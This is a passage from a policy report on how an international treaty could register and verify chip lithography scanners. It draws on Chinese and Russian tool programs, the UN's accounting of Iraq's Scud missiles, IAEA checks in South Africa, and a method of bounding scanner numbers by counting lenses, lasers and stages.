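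As a compromise, the treaty could require a state to declare a machine when EUV light first passes through the projection optics to the place where a wafer would sit. That would exclude bare light sources and most inspection equipment. The Shenzhen machine would probably have qualified in early 2025, when the Changchun institute got light into its optics. At this stage the state would declare only the site, the responsible organisation and the number of such machines. Details of capability could wait until the first printed wafer, and routine inspection until the machine started making chips for use. A state could avoid this rule by building machines and leaving them switched off, so the rule would also have to cover any machine with its optics and wafer stage in place, even if it had never been switched on.

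### One ring, several scanners

All of this assumes that each scanner has its own light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on a source that could supply several scanners. Their method, steady-state microbunching (SSMB), uses a storage ring, in which magnets keep electrons circulating at nearly the speed of light.

Electrons give off light when magnets bend their path. In an ordinary ring they are spread out and emit out of step, so doubling their number doubles the light. If they are packed into slices much thinner than the light's wavelength, they emit in step, and doubling their number quadruples the light. For EUV light the slices must be a few nanometres thick. SSMB uses lasers to form the slices and maintain them on every turn around the ring.

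The principle has some experimental support. *Update of Tsinghua SSMB EUV Light Source Development* (Deng, 2022) describes an experiment with two German institutes that produced microbunching in a ring 48 metres around. A second phase was meant to sustain it for about 1,000 turns. An EUV ring exists only as a design. *The lattice design for very high average power steady-state microbunching* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one that would give 350 watts, the first in which all the parameters fit together. *Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another that would give 1,000 watts. It needs a laser power of about a megawatt, roughly the most that the best optical cavities can store, while an earlier scheme needed about a gigawatt. The paper does not show that the beam would stay stable, or how to keep the lasers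 synchronised with the electrons. The AI Futures Project mentions reports of funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

The ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, so it would need a building of its own. Deng aims for more than 1,000 watts per lithography tool and wants each facility to serve several tools. If one ring fed five scanners, a registry that counts light sources would record one machine, and it would still record one if the fab added a sixth scanner. The problem extends beyond China, since the American company xLight wants to feed light from a particle accelerator into ASML scanners.

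It would be safer to count every station where a mask's image is projected onto a wafer as a scanner, and to register the ring separately, with its power and the number of ports light can leave through. A ring built for research could then stay in use without counting as a scanner. Inspectors would still have to check its unused ports on each visit, because a state could later connect a scanner to any of them.

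## Lithography programs in Russia, Belarus and other states

Outside China, Russia has the best-documented program for building lithography tools at home, with Belarus as its partner. Its machines so far suit chips of the 1990s and early 2000s, but it plans an EUV machine of its own design. A treaty would have to specify whether its registry covers tools this far behind.

### Two steppers from Zelenograd

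The work centres on the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), on the edge of Moscow, and Planar, a toolmaker in Minsk. Together they have developed two steppers, which a treaty that mentioned only scanners would not cover. Unlike a scanner, a stepper exposes a whole field of the wafer at once and then moves to the next.

The older design, the Progress STP-350, is for the 350 nm generation. Testing ended in December 2024, according to TrendForce (2025), and Moscow's mayor announced the machine in March 2025. It uses 365-nanometre light and exposes 43 wafers of 200 mm an hour, or 63 of 150 mm. According to www1.ru (2026), the basic price is just under 392 million roubles, and the machine takes 18 months to build after the buyer pays half the price in advance.

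ZNTC signed its first supply contract in September 2025, with a company in the Element group (www1.ru, 2025). But the first series-built machine will go to Mapper, a Moscow plant within the state conglomerate Rostec, according to *Россия запускает литографы в серию* (Dexter, 2026). The handover is planned for December 2026. Mapper makes microscopic mechanical devices in silicon and processes at most 5,000 wafers a year. The stepper could give that many wafers one exposure each in about five days.

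The 130 nm stepper is still a prototype. Russia's industry ministry ordered it in December 2021 for 5.55 billion roubles, to be finished by the end of 2026, according to CNews's *Производитель первого российского литографа оштрафован на сотню миллионов за срыв сроков* (2026). The contract specifies 193 and 248 nm light sources. ZNTC completed the third stage in August 2026, four months late, having built two prototype 193 nm lasers. The ministry demanded a penalty of 139 million roubles. ZNTC's head, Anatoly Kovalev, blamed EU sanctions for the delay and said the whole project would finish on time.

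Russia's industry minister said in September that acceptance tests of the country's 130 nm scanner were due to start in the autumn and end by the new year (РИА Новости, *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*, 2026). He added that the specification for a 90 nm scanner was ready and that a contractor was being selected.

ZNTC wants to begin series deliveries of the 130 nm machine in 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, thinks volume production is unlikely before 2029. The program's record supports his estimate. According to an article on laser.nsc.ru, a deputy industry minister had expected production of the 350 nm tool to start in 2024 and production of the 130 nm tool to start in 2026. The 350 nm tool is about two years behind that schedule.

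### Planar's part, and the paper trail

Planar supplied lithography equipment to the Soviet chip industry. A consultant quoted in Dexter's *Чипы без ASML* (2026) says that Planar has kept its engineering tradition from that time and holds the main expertise in its joint projects with Russia, while Russia orders, integrates and pays for the tools. Planar is now developing a machine to draw masks for the 90 to 65 nm generations, and others to inspect them or repair defects with a laser. Most of these tools are due in 2026 and the last in 2027.

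If Russia joined the treaty without Belarus, the treaty would leave out the partner with most of the lithography know-how. Customs records might not show equipment moving between the two countries, because they belong to the same customs union.

Russia has published far more about these tools than China has about the Shanghai scanners. The public file on the 130 nm contract includes the penalty claim, the price, the deadlines and the two sites where the prototype is to be set up. The laser goes to a company called NM-Tech, and the stepper stays at ZNTC. Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Domestic 350-nm Chip Lithography Machine in Industrial Catalog* reports that the 350 nm tool has an entry in a state catalogue of industrial products.

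A June 2026 tender for transporting prototypes revealed that ZNTC had built another machine, an electron-beam tool that draws patterns of the 150 nm generation without a mask. In April, www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026) had reported that Kovalev said in an interview that the tool was under development. CNews reported in July that the prototypes were being tested. Inspectors could look for such tenders in any country that publishes them, but Russia could stop publishing them at any time, and every one of these documents comes from the state or its contractors.

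Russian chipmakers have relied on foreign lithography machines, and Dutch media report that they imported old ASML systems from China, according to heise's *Chip production*. ASML's shipment files might still list those machines at their first address, which would place them in the wrong country.

### An EUV machine at a different wavelength

Russia's most ambitious plan comes from the Institute for Physics of Microstructures in Nizhny Novgorod, which worked with ASML and the optics maker Zeiss on EUV from the mid-1990s until 2014. Chkhalo (2024) sets out the institute's case for a Russian machine in *Новая концепция развития высокопроизводительной рентгеновской литографии*. He is convinced that copying ASML's scanner would fail, because ASML combined the best components from around the world and no single country is likely to do the same. The Shenzhen project is a test of that view. Chkhalo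 proposes a simpler machine that uses light of 11.2 nanometres instead of 13.5.

The finest line an optical system can print is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ NA. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the process. ASML's standard EUV scanner has an NA of 0.33 and, with *k* at 0.32, prints lines of about 13 nanometres. At a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres, an NA of 0.27 gives the same result, and mirrors for a smaller NA are much easier to shape.

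The change also allows a different light source. ASML's tin droplets leave residue that ruins mirrors, so its machines need elaborate protection. Chkhalo proposes firing a laser at xenon instead, an inert gas that cannot coat the mirrors.

He expects 60 wafers an hour, against 160 for the ASML machine he uses as a comparison. The laser would have a sixth of the power of ASML's, and xenon would turn about half as much of that power into useful light. Those two differences alone would cut output to about 13 wafers an hour. More reflective mirrors, a better light collector, and smaller losses in the gas barrier and the resist would then raise output a little more than fourfold, to about 58.

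Some of those gains have been measured. The institute has made mirrors that reflect 72 percent of the light at 11.4 nanometres, but the gains in the barrier and the resist have only been calculated. The laser is a bigger gap, because the existing prototype delivers about 1 kilowatt and the design needs 3.6. With that prototype, the same calculation gives 16 wafers an hour, even if everything else works.

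Chkhalo's paper describes three stages of development without dates. A later roadmap, reported by DIGITIMES and in 3DTested's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*, supplies them:

| Period | Chip generation | Projection mirrors | Overlay | Exposure area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2028 | 40 nm | 2 | 10 nm | 3 × 3 mm |
| 2029–2032 | 28 nm, perhaps 14 nm | 4 | 5 nm | 26 × 0.5 mm |
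| 2033–2036 | Below 10 nm | 6 | 2 nm | 26 × 2 mm |

The machine planned for 2028 would expose little more than five wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier plan aimed at a 7 nm tool by that year, so the goal has moved back by at least five years. There seems to be no public report of a complete 11.2-nanometre machine, but the institute built an experimental stand for 13.5-nanometre lithography around 2011, so it has some experience of assembling the parts.

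If the treaty defined EUV as 13.5-nanometre light, Russia could build an EUV scanner that used a different wavelength and not have to declare it. Russian scientists also tend to call the method X-ray lithography. A rule that covered all projection tools using wavelengths shorter than, say, 100 nanometres would avoid both problems.

### Other designs on paper

Two more Russian projects exist only as designs. One is an electron-beam machine that uses many beams at once. According to *В России разработали многолучевой литограф, который в 3000 раз быстрее обычного* (Dexter, 2026), its developers calculate that it would pattern a wafer in five to seven minutes, while a single beam takes one and a half to two weeks. At that rate, it would pattern about ten wafers an hour. The first prototype is about three years away.

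The other is OREL-7, which would use X-rays of 0.7 nanometres. The program of ИФП СО РАН's February seminar in Novosibirsk, *I Конференция-семинар «Физические проблемы технологии рентгеновской литографии»* (2026), lists it as a "design vision". A separate idea, maskless X-ray lithography in Zelenograd, is too poorly documented for this report to give a specification or a date. The maskless machine known to exist there is ZNTC's electron-beam tool.

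There seems to be no reliable public account of a program in India, Iran or North Korea to build lithography tools for chip production. India probably has no large program, since its government promotes the chip industry openly and would have good reason to announce a home-built scanner. The lack of public accounts is much weaker evidence that Iran and North Korea have no program, since both have built nuclear facilities in secret. Still, a country with no advanced fab has little use for an advanced scanner, and would need many other machines before it could make a chip with one.

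### How far these tools are from an AI chip

The leading AI chips are made on 5 nm-class processes or better, and China makes its own AI chips at 7 nm. The tightest wiring in a 7 nm process has lines roughly 20 nanometres wide. An immersion scanner prints lines about 40 nanometres wide in one exposure, so it can reach 20 nanometres by interleaving two exposures. A stepper that prints 130-nanometre lines would need six or seven exposures for the same layer, each aligned to within a few nanometres of the others.

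No overlay figure is public for ZNTC's machine, but SMEE's KrF scanner, which has a slightly finer resolution, reportedly has an overlay of 15 nanometres, almost the width of the lines. Other forms of multipatterning grow extra lines beside the printed ones and so need less alignment, but the fab must still cut those lines in exactly the right places. Neither of ZNTC's steppers offers a realistic path to an AI chip, partly because they take wafers of at most 200 mm, while advanced production lines use 300 mm wafers.

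The EUV machine planned for 2028 would print finer lines, but only over 9 square millimetres at a time. The largest AI chips cover more than 800 square millimetres, so a fab would have to stitch together about ninety exposures for each layer.

The machine planned for the 2030s, by contrast, would make 1,200 wafer exposures a day if it reached Chkhalo's 60 wafers an hour and ran for 20 hours. That is enough for 60 finished wafers a day of a chip with 20 EUV layers, before losses. ASML expects to be much further ahead by then. One EUV model it is developing is meant to expose at least 300 wafers an hour with an overlay of 0.8 nanometres or better, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. As with the Shanghai scanners, though, a state that wanted AI chips badly enough might accept an uncompetitive machine.

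### List the tools, give notice of the program, or ignore both

The case for ignoring Russia's present tools is that they can't make the chips the treaty is about. Inspectors have limited time, and visiting Mapper's stepper would leave them less for immersion scanners. If Russia had to list a 365-nanometre stepper, equal treatment would also require every fab and university with an old Nikon or Canon machine of the same kind to list theirs, adding thousands of tools that nobody is worried about to the registry.

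However, registering machines is easiest when production starts. ZNTC needs 18 months to build a stepper and has few customers, so inspectors could record every machine from the first one onward. They would also get to know the people and workshops that may later build more advanced tools. If registration began only after a maker had built a dangerous tool, inspectors would not know how many machines it had already produced.

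A middle course would be notice of the program, in which Russia and Belarus would report which organisations are developing lithography tools, where they work, what resolution they are aiming for and which prototypes exist. Russia would give up little, since it already publishes most of this information. A state could, however, leave a secret program out of its notice. States would also exaggerate their progress, if Russian roadmaps are any guide. Inspectors who took those roadmaps literally would have been preparing for a 7 nm tool in 2028.

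Notice still seems the best choice for now, provided that it comes with a right to visit when a prototype is finished. The steppers would stay off the registry, but ZNTC would log every machine it builds and hand over the log if a later model had to be listed. That would preserve most of the benefit of early listing. The EUV project should move from notice to listing as soon as light passes through a machine's projection optics, the same point suggested above for the Shenzhen prototype. On the current roadmap, this could happen by 2028, long before the machine could make an AI chip.

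States without a known program should also have to declare that they have none. Inspectors could not verify the declaration at the time, but if evidence of a hidden workshop turned up later, the state would have made a false declaration, which is easier to act on than a failure to volunteer information.

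## How Iraq's imported and home-built missiles were counted

In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had to count ballistic missiles that Iraq had both bought abroad and tried to build at home. The imported missiles were Soviet Scud-Bs, which had a range of about 300 kilometres. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraqi missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find them and oversee their destruction. Inspectors eventually accounted for nearly all the imported missiles but never did the same for the home-built ones.

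### The imported missiles

Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scuds. The supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM's report of January 1999, which two Security Council members circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), calls this data essential. It breaks the total down as follows:

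| Fate of the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other uses before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Iran–Iraq War, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for some firings |
| Tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for some tests |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with outside confirmation for nearly all firings |
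| Destruction under UNSCOM's supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
| Secret destruction by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents, and remains of 83 engines |

The serial numbers mattered most for the 85 missiles that Iraq had hidden. In 1991 it declared only 48 of the missiles it had left. In March 1992 it admitted to the others and said it had already destroyed them. According to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, inspectors dug up the remains and compared the serial numbers with the supplier's. They identified 83 engines, which left two missiles missing. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 imported missiles had been "effectively accounted for".

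The usual figure of 817 missiles accounted for is right, but inspectors saw the destruction or remains of only 131. For the other 686, they relied on Iraqi documents, which outsiders could only partly confirm. UNMOVIC (2003) still doubted Iraq's claim that it had used 14 missiles as targets to practice shooting missiles down. It questioned whether Iraq would have used valuable weapons that way, and could not rule out that Iraq had kept some.

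The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) describes a list that investigators found after the American-led invasion of 2003 and that Iraq had apparently never given to the UN. It gave the serial number and fate of every imported missile, but Iraq's own tally reached only 816, three short of the total. One gap arose because technicians had swapped engines before a test flight, while a diary still recorded the original engine as used. Another involved a nozzle with a partly illegible number, and the likely readings matched no missile that Iraq had ever received. Part of the third missile was found in the debris in 1992, but nobody could find it again in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group considered the last two cases still open.

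The supplier's total was less useful for warheads. Iraq had also imported 819 of these, and said it had made another 121. By June 1998 inspectors had excavated every declared site that might hold remains, and about 25 imported and 25 home-built warheads were still missing. Iraq's documents on the Gulf War firings gave no serial numbers for the warheads. The Iraq Survey Group found that during the destruction it became unclear which warheads were imported and which were Iraqi. A registry would have the same problem if a fab fitted domestic modules to ASML scanners and kept no record of which modules went into which machine.

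### The home-built missiles

Iraq began copying the Scud in 1987, and in early 1988 it told its factories to plan for 1,000 missiles. It later maintained that it had produced no working missiles by January 1991. For years it also told inspectors that its engine programme, Project 1728, was mainly about welding and other technologies for making agricultural pumps. George reported in *Flight International* in 1995 that outsiders had thought Iraq's only Scud engines were Soviet. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq began to release documents it had withheld.

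Late that year Iraq handed over an inventory of the missiles it had secretly destroyed, which listed seven home-built missiles as well as the 85 imported ones. Iraq said the seven were "training" missiles, or perhaps only engines, that it had given to the army. Inspectors found no remains of them at the declared sites. That left two of the 819 imported missiles unresolved, and all seven of the home-built ones that Iraq admitted to. Inspectors also had no outside figure against which to check Iraq's count of seven.

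Experts who met in Baghdad in February 1998 thought production records offered the best chance of a full picture of Iraq's warhead production, but Iraq provided none. Iraq declared a total of about 80 combustion chambers, the part of the engine where fuel burns, and said it had rejected 54 to 57 of them. It then conceded that it had estimated the number of rejects from expected production, so roughly 70 percent of the total rested on an estimate. The surviving papers often recorded plans. One from April 1990 assigned various organisations to secure missiles and launchers for a new brigade, but it could not show whether the brigade received any.

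Imported parts gave inspectors an upper limit on the number of new missile engines Iraq could have built. Iraq said it could not make turbopumps, which force propellant into the engine, and had ordered 305 from a foreign company. The company supplied data on the order and the deliveries, and documents showed that 35 pumps had arrived. If Iraq was telling the truth about its abilities, it could not have built more than 35 new engines without taking pumps from Soviet ones, and it might have built far fewer. The limit also held only if Iraq had no second supplier, and some governments never answered UNSCOM's questions about parts.

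Excavation worked much less well than it had for the imported missiles. Iraq first said it had blown up many of the engine parts in the desert. When inspectors recovered too few, Iraq said it had dug up most of the missing ones and melted them. When the melted metal did not account for them either, Iraq said it had thrown the rest into rivers. Inspectors resorted to weighing everything. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes of parts and tools, and it presented 91 ingots that weighed 89 tonnes. But the foundries had also melted other metal at the same time, and only 24 ingots showed signs of engine parts. The ingots contained evidence of just three turbopumps. Such remains can prove that at least three pumps no longer exist, but not how many Iraq had to begin with.

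Interviews could lead inspectors to a site or a document, but they were a poor basis for a count. Iraq appears to have compiled its own account of the secret destruction by questioning more than 100 soldiers and others who had seen it, or claimed to have, instead of matching serial numbers. The Iraq Survey Group thought this method too error-prone for an official declaration. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, Iraq was still offering UNMOVIC names, including those of 46 engineers and scientists from Project 1728.

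Inspectors also checked Iraq's statements against each other and against what its engineers could do. Iraq declared that it had used some turbopumps in engine tests, but UNSCOM had documents showing that those pumps arrived six months after the supposed tests. The documents proved the declaration wrong but did not show where the pumps had gone. In July 1998 a panel of experts concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, with difficulty, but could neither make nor assemble the gyroscopes that guide a missile. A large home-built force was therefore unlikely, though a handful of missiles with imported gyroscopes remained possible.

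### What Iraq turned out to have

Outside estimates of Iraq's remaining Scuds were much higher. The director of the CIA said in 1992 that Iraq had kept "perhaps hundreds", and his successor put the number at 100 to 200, according to the US Department of Defense. Before the 2003 invasion, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* cited gaps in Iraq's accounts as a sign of a covert force of up to a few dozen. The British defence secretary, George Robertson, more cautiously told Parliament in 1999 that Iraq might have concealed a small number, partly because it had made components itself (Hansard, 1999).

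The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles after 1991, but Iraq's former minister for military industry believed that two to four had survived, because Saddam Hussein's son Qusay had seemed irritated when an official kept raising the discrepancy. Investigators checked reported hiding places and found nothing. UNMOVIC later remarked, with some justification, that the UN's assessments had been more accurate than the others. However, nobody seems to have identified the remains of the seven training missiles, and the number of home-built warheads was never settled.

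The CIA mistakenly took missing evidence to mean that Iraq had a stock of missiles. Iraq had other reasons to keep poor accounts. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq obstructed inspections partly because it feared they would show Iran how weak it was. A state with an unreliable scanner might hide its production records for a similar reason.

Before 1995, UNSCOM had also made the opposite mistake by accepting Iraq's declarations at face value, and it later had to revise several favourable conclusions it had reported about Iraq's compliance. In those years Iraq was hiding imported gyroscopes, engine-making equipment and other items. Accounts that balance are reassuring only if inspectors have evidence for them besides the state's own declaration.

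### South Africa's operating records

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after years of enriching uranium at a plant outside international safeguards. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check whether South Africa's first declaration was complete. The IAEA reported its first results in September 1992, in its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations*.

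The usual method is to compare what went into a plant with what came out. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product, rich in the isotope uranium-235, and a large amount of waste called tails. All the uranium-235 that went in should be in one or the other. But South Africa had considered the tails worthless and hauled them away, a participant recalls in *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, a transcript from the American national laboratory PNNL. Small measurement errors also matter because there are so many tonnes of tails. If a plant has 100 tonnes, for example, an error of 0.025 percentage points in their uranium-235 content moves the balance by 25 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

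Inspectors used the plant's daily records to judge how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. A standard safeguards agreement requires a state to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had detailed records covering about 15. By September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of them, including those for periods when the plant was shut down. The IAEA concluded that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with the feed, given the normal uncertainties in such data.

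The plant produced less weapon-grade uranium than expected, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), which made the shutdown records important. An inspector who multiplied its design capacity by its years of operation would have overestimated its output and looked for uranium that had never existed. The same could happen with a scanner factory held back by late parts, as Aishengna's reportedly is.

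South Africa's cooperation made this work possible. The country opened every site of its former programme to the IAEA, according to SIPRI's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) explains that inspectors needed access to closed plants as well as old records. But South Africa did not reveal until March 1993, six months after the first completeness report, that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. The IAEA then had to add weapons specialists to its team and widen the investigation.

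### Records for a first count of scanners

For a scanner baseline, the most useful record would be the factory's build file for each machine, with the serial numbers of its main modules. Inspectors should also ask for records of failed acceptance tests and scrap, since rejected parts were the largest gap in Iraq's engine accounts. Logs of incoming lenses and stages would help check the total. So would installation and exposure logs from the fabs, because a state would find it harder to falsify several companies' records consistently than one company's. Inspectors should insist on the original files, because a summary prepared for the treaty might repeat Iraq's mistake of relying on people's memories.

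These records should be easier to find than South Africa's, because Yuliangsheng and Aishengna are only a few years old and most of their files are presumably digital. The greater risk is that someone deletes the files or scraps early prototypes before inspectors arrive. A treaty should therefore require states, from the day they sign, to preserve all these records and forbid them to dismantle a scanner without inspectors present. Iraq destroyed missiles in secret, which removed physical evidence and prolonged the inspections by years, even though the missiles were gone, as far as anyone can tell. If inspectors monitor production as it happens, they will only have to reconstruct the history of machines built before monitoring began.

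Even with good records, some machines will probably remain unaccounted for. In Iraq, inspectors could not account for 0.2 percent of the imported missiles and about a fifth of the home-built warheads. A fifth of the 25 to 29 immersion scanners that China may have by the end of 2027 would be five or six machines. That is probably too high for a state that cooperates, because scanners, unlike warheads, are not destroyed in use and stay on a fab floor where inspectors can see them. One or two missing machines seems more likely, most probably prototypes such as SMEE's SSA800, along with a larger number of loose modules.

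Such a gap is stronger evidence of hidden scanners when fewer honest states have one. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a state is hiding scanners. If 95 percent of states that hide scanners would have a gap in their records, but so would 80 percent of honest states, finding a gap raises that probability only to about 12 percent. If good record-keeping reduced the share of honest states with gaps to 5 percent, the same finding would raise it to about 68 percent. Strict rules on records therefore make gaps rarer and more informative.

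The treaty would also have to settle who must prove what. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information and the Security Council had made disclosure Iraq's duty. Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted that duty. China would be negotiating as an equal and is unlikely to agree to prove that it has no hidden scanners. It might agree to specific steps for any machine it cannot account for, such as letting inspectors visit the place where it says it scrapped the machine and question the people who did the work. If those steps did not establish what happened to the machine, it would stay on the registry as unresolved, and neither side could treat it as found or destroyed.

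## Counting scanners through their light sources, optics and stages

Iraq could not have built more new engines than it had turbopumps, so inspectors had an upper limit that didn't depend on Iraq's own count of engines. A similar limit could work for home-built scanners. Every immersion scanner needs a laser, a projection lens and a wafer stage, which are all hard to make and usually come from different organisations. If inspectors knew how many of each a country had, they could work out the largest number of scanners it could have assembled, even if the scanner factory had lost or falsified its records.

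### What the three components do

The light in a DUV scanner comes from an excimer laser, which sends high-voltage pulses through a mixture of gases. In the 193-nanometre kind, the pulses make argon and fluorine atoms pair up for an instant, and the pairs give off light as they fall apart. Jiang (2022), in *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography*, explains that immersion scanners use lasers with two gas chambers. The first makes a weak beam with a very precise wavelength, and the second amplifies it. A lens bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount, so any drift blurs the image. Jiang puts the limit on drift at 0.030 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) for 28 nm chips and 0.012 picometres, or about one part in 16 million, for 7 nm chips.

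The projection lens shrinks the mask's image and focuses it on the wafer. It is a column of 15 to 20 separate lenses, each 20 to 30 centimetres across. ASML's immersion lenses have a numerical aperture of 1.35 and print lines of 38 nanometres. The best dry ASML scanner on Jiang's list has a numerical aperture of 0.93 and prints lines of 65 nanometres.

The stage carries the wafer under the lens. Modern stages have two tables, so the scanner can measure one wafer while it exposes another. According to the draft prospectus (2020) of U-Precision, a Beijing stage maker, the stage's average position error determines overlay, its jitter affects resolution, and its speed determines throughput. U-Precision was then developing an immersion stage with an average error of 2.5 nanometres and an acceleration of 3.2 g. That stage also had to swap its two tables without breaking the film of water under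 the lens.

A scanner that lacks any of these components can't print, and a weaker substitute makes a weaker scanner. A scanner normally keeps the same lens and stage for life, though a fab may replace the stage's motors, sensors or damaged table. The laser's chambers wear out much sooner, because each discharge erodes the electrodes and leaves metal dust in the gas. A laser that fires 6,000 pulses a second for ten hours a day fires about 79 billion a year. If a chamber lasted 40 billion pulses, a figure invented for illustration, a scanner with a two-chamber laser would need about four new chambers a year, or about 40 over ten years with the same lens.

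### The Chinese makers

The South Korean journalist 배 (2026), in *[중국판 ASML 프로젝트] ②'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, names RSLaser as the leading Chinese organisation for lasers, U-Precision for stages, and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Changchun and Shanghai, for optics. But 배 says nobody has officially confirmed whether U-Precision is involved in Aishengna's immersion scanner, and describes RSLaser's involvement only as possible. Inspectors would therefore begin with a list of possible suppliers. The AI Futures Project also treats the state of China's component makers as an open question.

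RSLaser shipped its first high-power excimer laser in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware. It has a 193-nanometre prototype that fires 4,000 pulses a second and is meant for 90 and 65 nm scanners. Tom's Hardware considers the prototype generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner needs. The gap may be smaller, because Jiang, who is affiliated with RSLaser and so has an interest, gives the same wavelength limits for dry 65 nm scanners as for 28 nm immersion scanners. If the prototype meets those limits, it might serve a slow 28 nm scanner, but 7 nm chips would need a wavelength two and a half times as steady. RSLaser's production figures are not public.

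Even less is known about lenses. The Changchun institute reportedly got light through the optics of the Shenzhen EUV prototype, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for how many immersion lenses it or any Chinese company has made. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, two anonymous forum users, tokenanalyst and sunnymaxi, mention Changchun Guoke Precision and Beijing Guowang Optics as lens makers but disagree about the apertures. A third user claims that Guowang makes a lens with a numerical aperture of 1.35. An inspector could treat these posts as leads at most. If Stanciuc is right that the Shanghai scanner uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, China may not yet be producing a usable immersion lens.

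U-Precision has published the most, though its figures stop at 2019. The company grew out of research at Tsinghua University, and SMEE was its only named customer for scanner stages. It had shipped a stage for dry scanners, but the immersion version was still in development. Its sales of scanner stages fell from 15.2 million yuan in 2017 to 8 million in 2018 and nothing in 2019. An inspector couldn't convert these sums into a number of stages without delivery notes, because U-Precision sometimes delivered only designs and technical documents.

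### Parts from Japan and elsewhere

Reports disagree about how much of the Shanghai scanner is foreign. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that nobody knew what Japanese parts it contained, if any. In August the same outlet attributed the scanner's low output to late deliveries of Japanese parts. Neither article identified the parts. Lasers are one possibility, since Japan's Gigaphoton makes 193-nanometre excimer lasers. Gigaphoton and two other foreign companies, Coherent and ASML's Cymer, together hold more than 80 percent of the market for these lasers. But no report says that Aishengna buys from Gigaphoton.

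A Chinese component may depend on imports. U-Precision's largest supplier in 2019 was the American company Zygo, which sold it optical parts, among other things. The optical parts were probably for the laser instruments that track a stage's position.

Foreign parts are useful to inspectors because they mean that a domestically built scanner still has an outside supplier. If one Japanese company made a part that every Aishengna scanner needed, its shipment records would put an upper bound on the number of scanners, as ASML's records do for imported machines. Component makers can keep very good counts. *Cymer, Nikon Mark Shipment of 1000th Excimer Laser Light Source*, an old trade notice, gives the model of the thousandth laser Cymer shipped to Nikon and the model of scanner it was going into.

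### The component balance

For each component, the calculation would be:

possible scanners = components made + imported + salvaged − scrapped − in stock − used as spares

The scarcest component sets the ceiling. Here is an example in which every number is invented:

| | Lenses | Lasers | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 30 | 28 | 33 |
| Imported | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Salvaged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrapped | 2 | 1 | 2 |
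| In stock | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Used as spares | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Possible scanners | 25 | 30 | 27 |

The country has enough lenses for 25 scanners, so its spare lasers and stages don't raise the number it could have built. If it declares 22 scanners, three lenses are unaccounted for. They might be in half-built scanners, on a test bench at an optics institute, or in three hidden scanners. Inspectors would ask to see them. If all three turned up outside a working scanner, the declaration would be complete, provided the lens figures were true.

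Inspectors can also use the balance to detect false component figures. If they counted 27 working scanners in the country's fabs, at least two lenses must have come from an undeclared source.

Inspectors would have to count the stock at every factory on the same date. Otherwise a lens that moved from the optics workshop to the scanner factory between two visits could appear in both counts or in neither. Inspectors would also have to count lenses inside unfinished scanners as stock, since those machines can't print yet.

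Salvage is a large unknown for China because the country has so many imported scanners to take apart. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 ASML immersion scanners operate there. Lenses from 7 percent of them would supply the 25 scanners that Aishengna reportedly plans to build in 2026 and 2027.

Moving a lens from one scanner to another disables the first, so the number of working scanners in the country stays the same unless the first had already broken down. Inspectors should therefore balance lenses against scanners for the whole country, including its ASML scanners, and not just for home-built machines. With 350 imported lenses and 25 home-built ones, China could have at most 375 working immersion scanners, however often it moved lenses between machines.

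American policy could make salvage more common. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales of immersion scanners to China, and the Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing the ones already there. @lithos_graphein argues that this would leave Aishengna free to take those scanners apart and copy them. Even if it didn't, fabs would have more broken scanners and more reason to trade parts. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs already use third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. The balance should count those parts as spares, but a fab that bought them quietly may have poor records of them.

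### Which component to count

Lenses would be the best component to count. Each scanner has one lens for its whole working life, and an immersion lens has little use outside an immersion scanner. The number of lenses, minus a few spares and rejects, is therefore close to the number of scanners.

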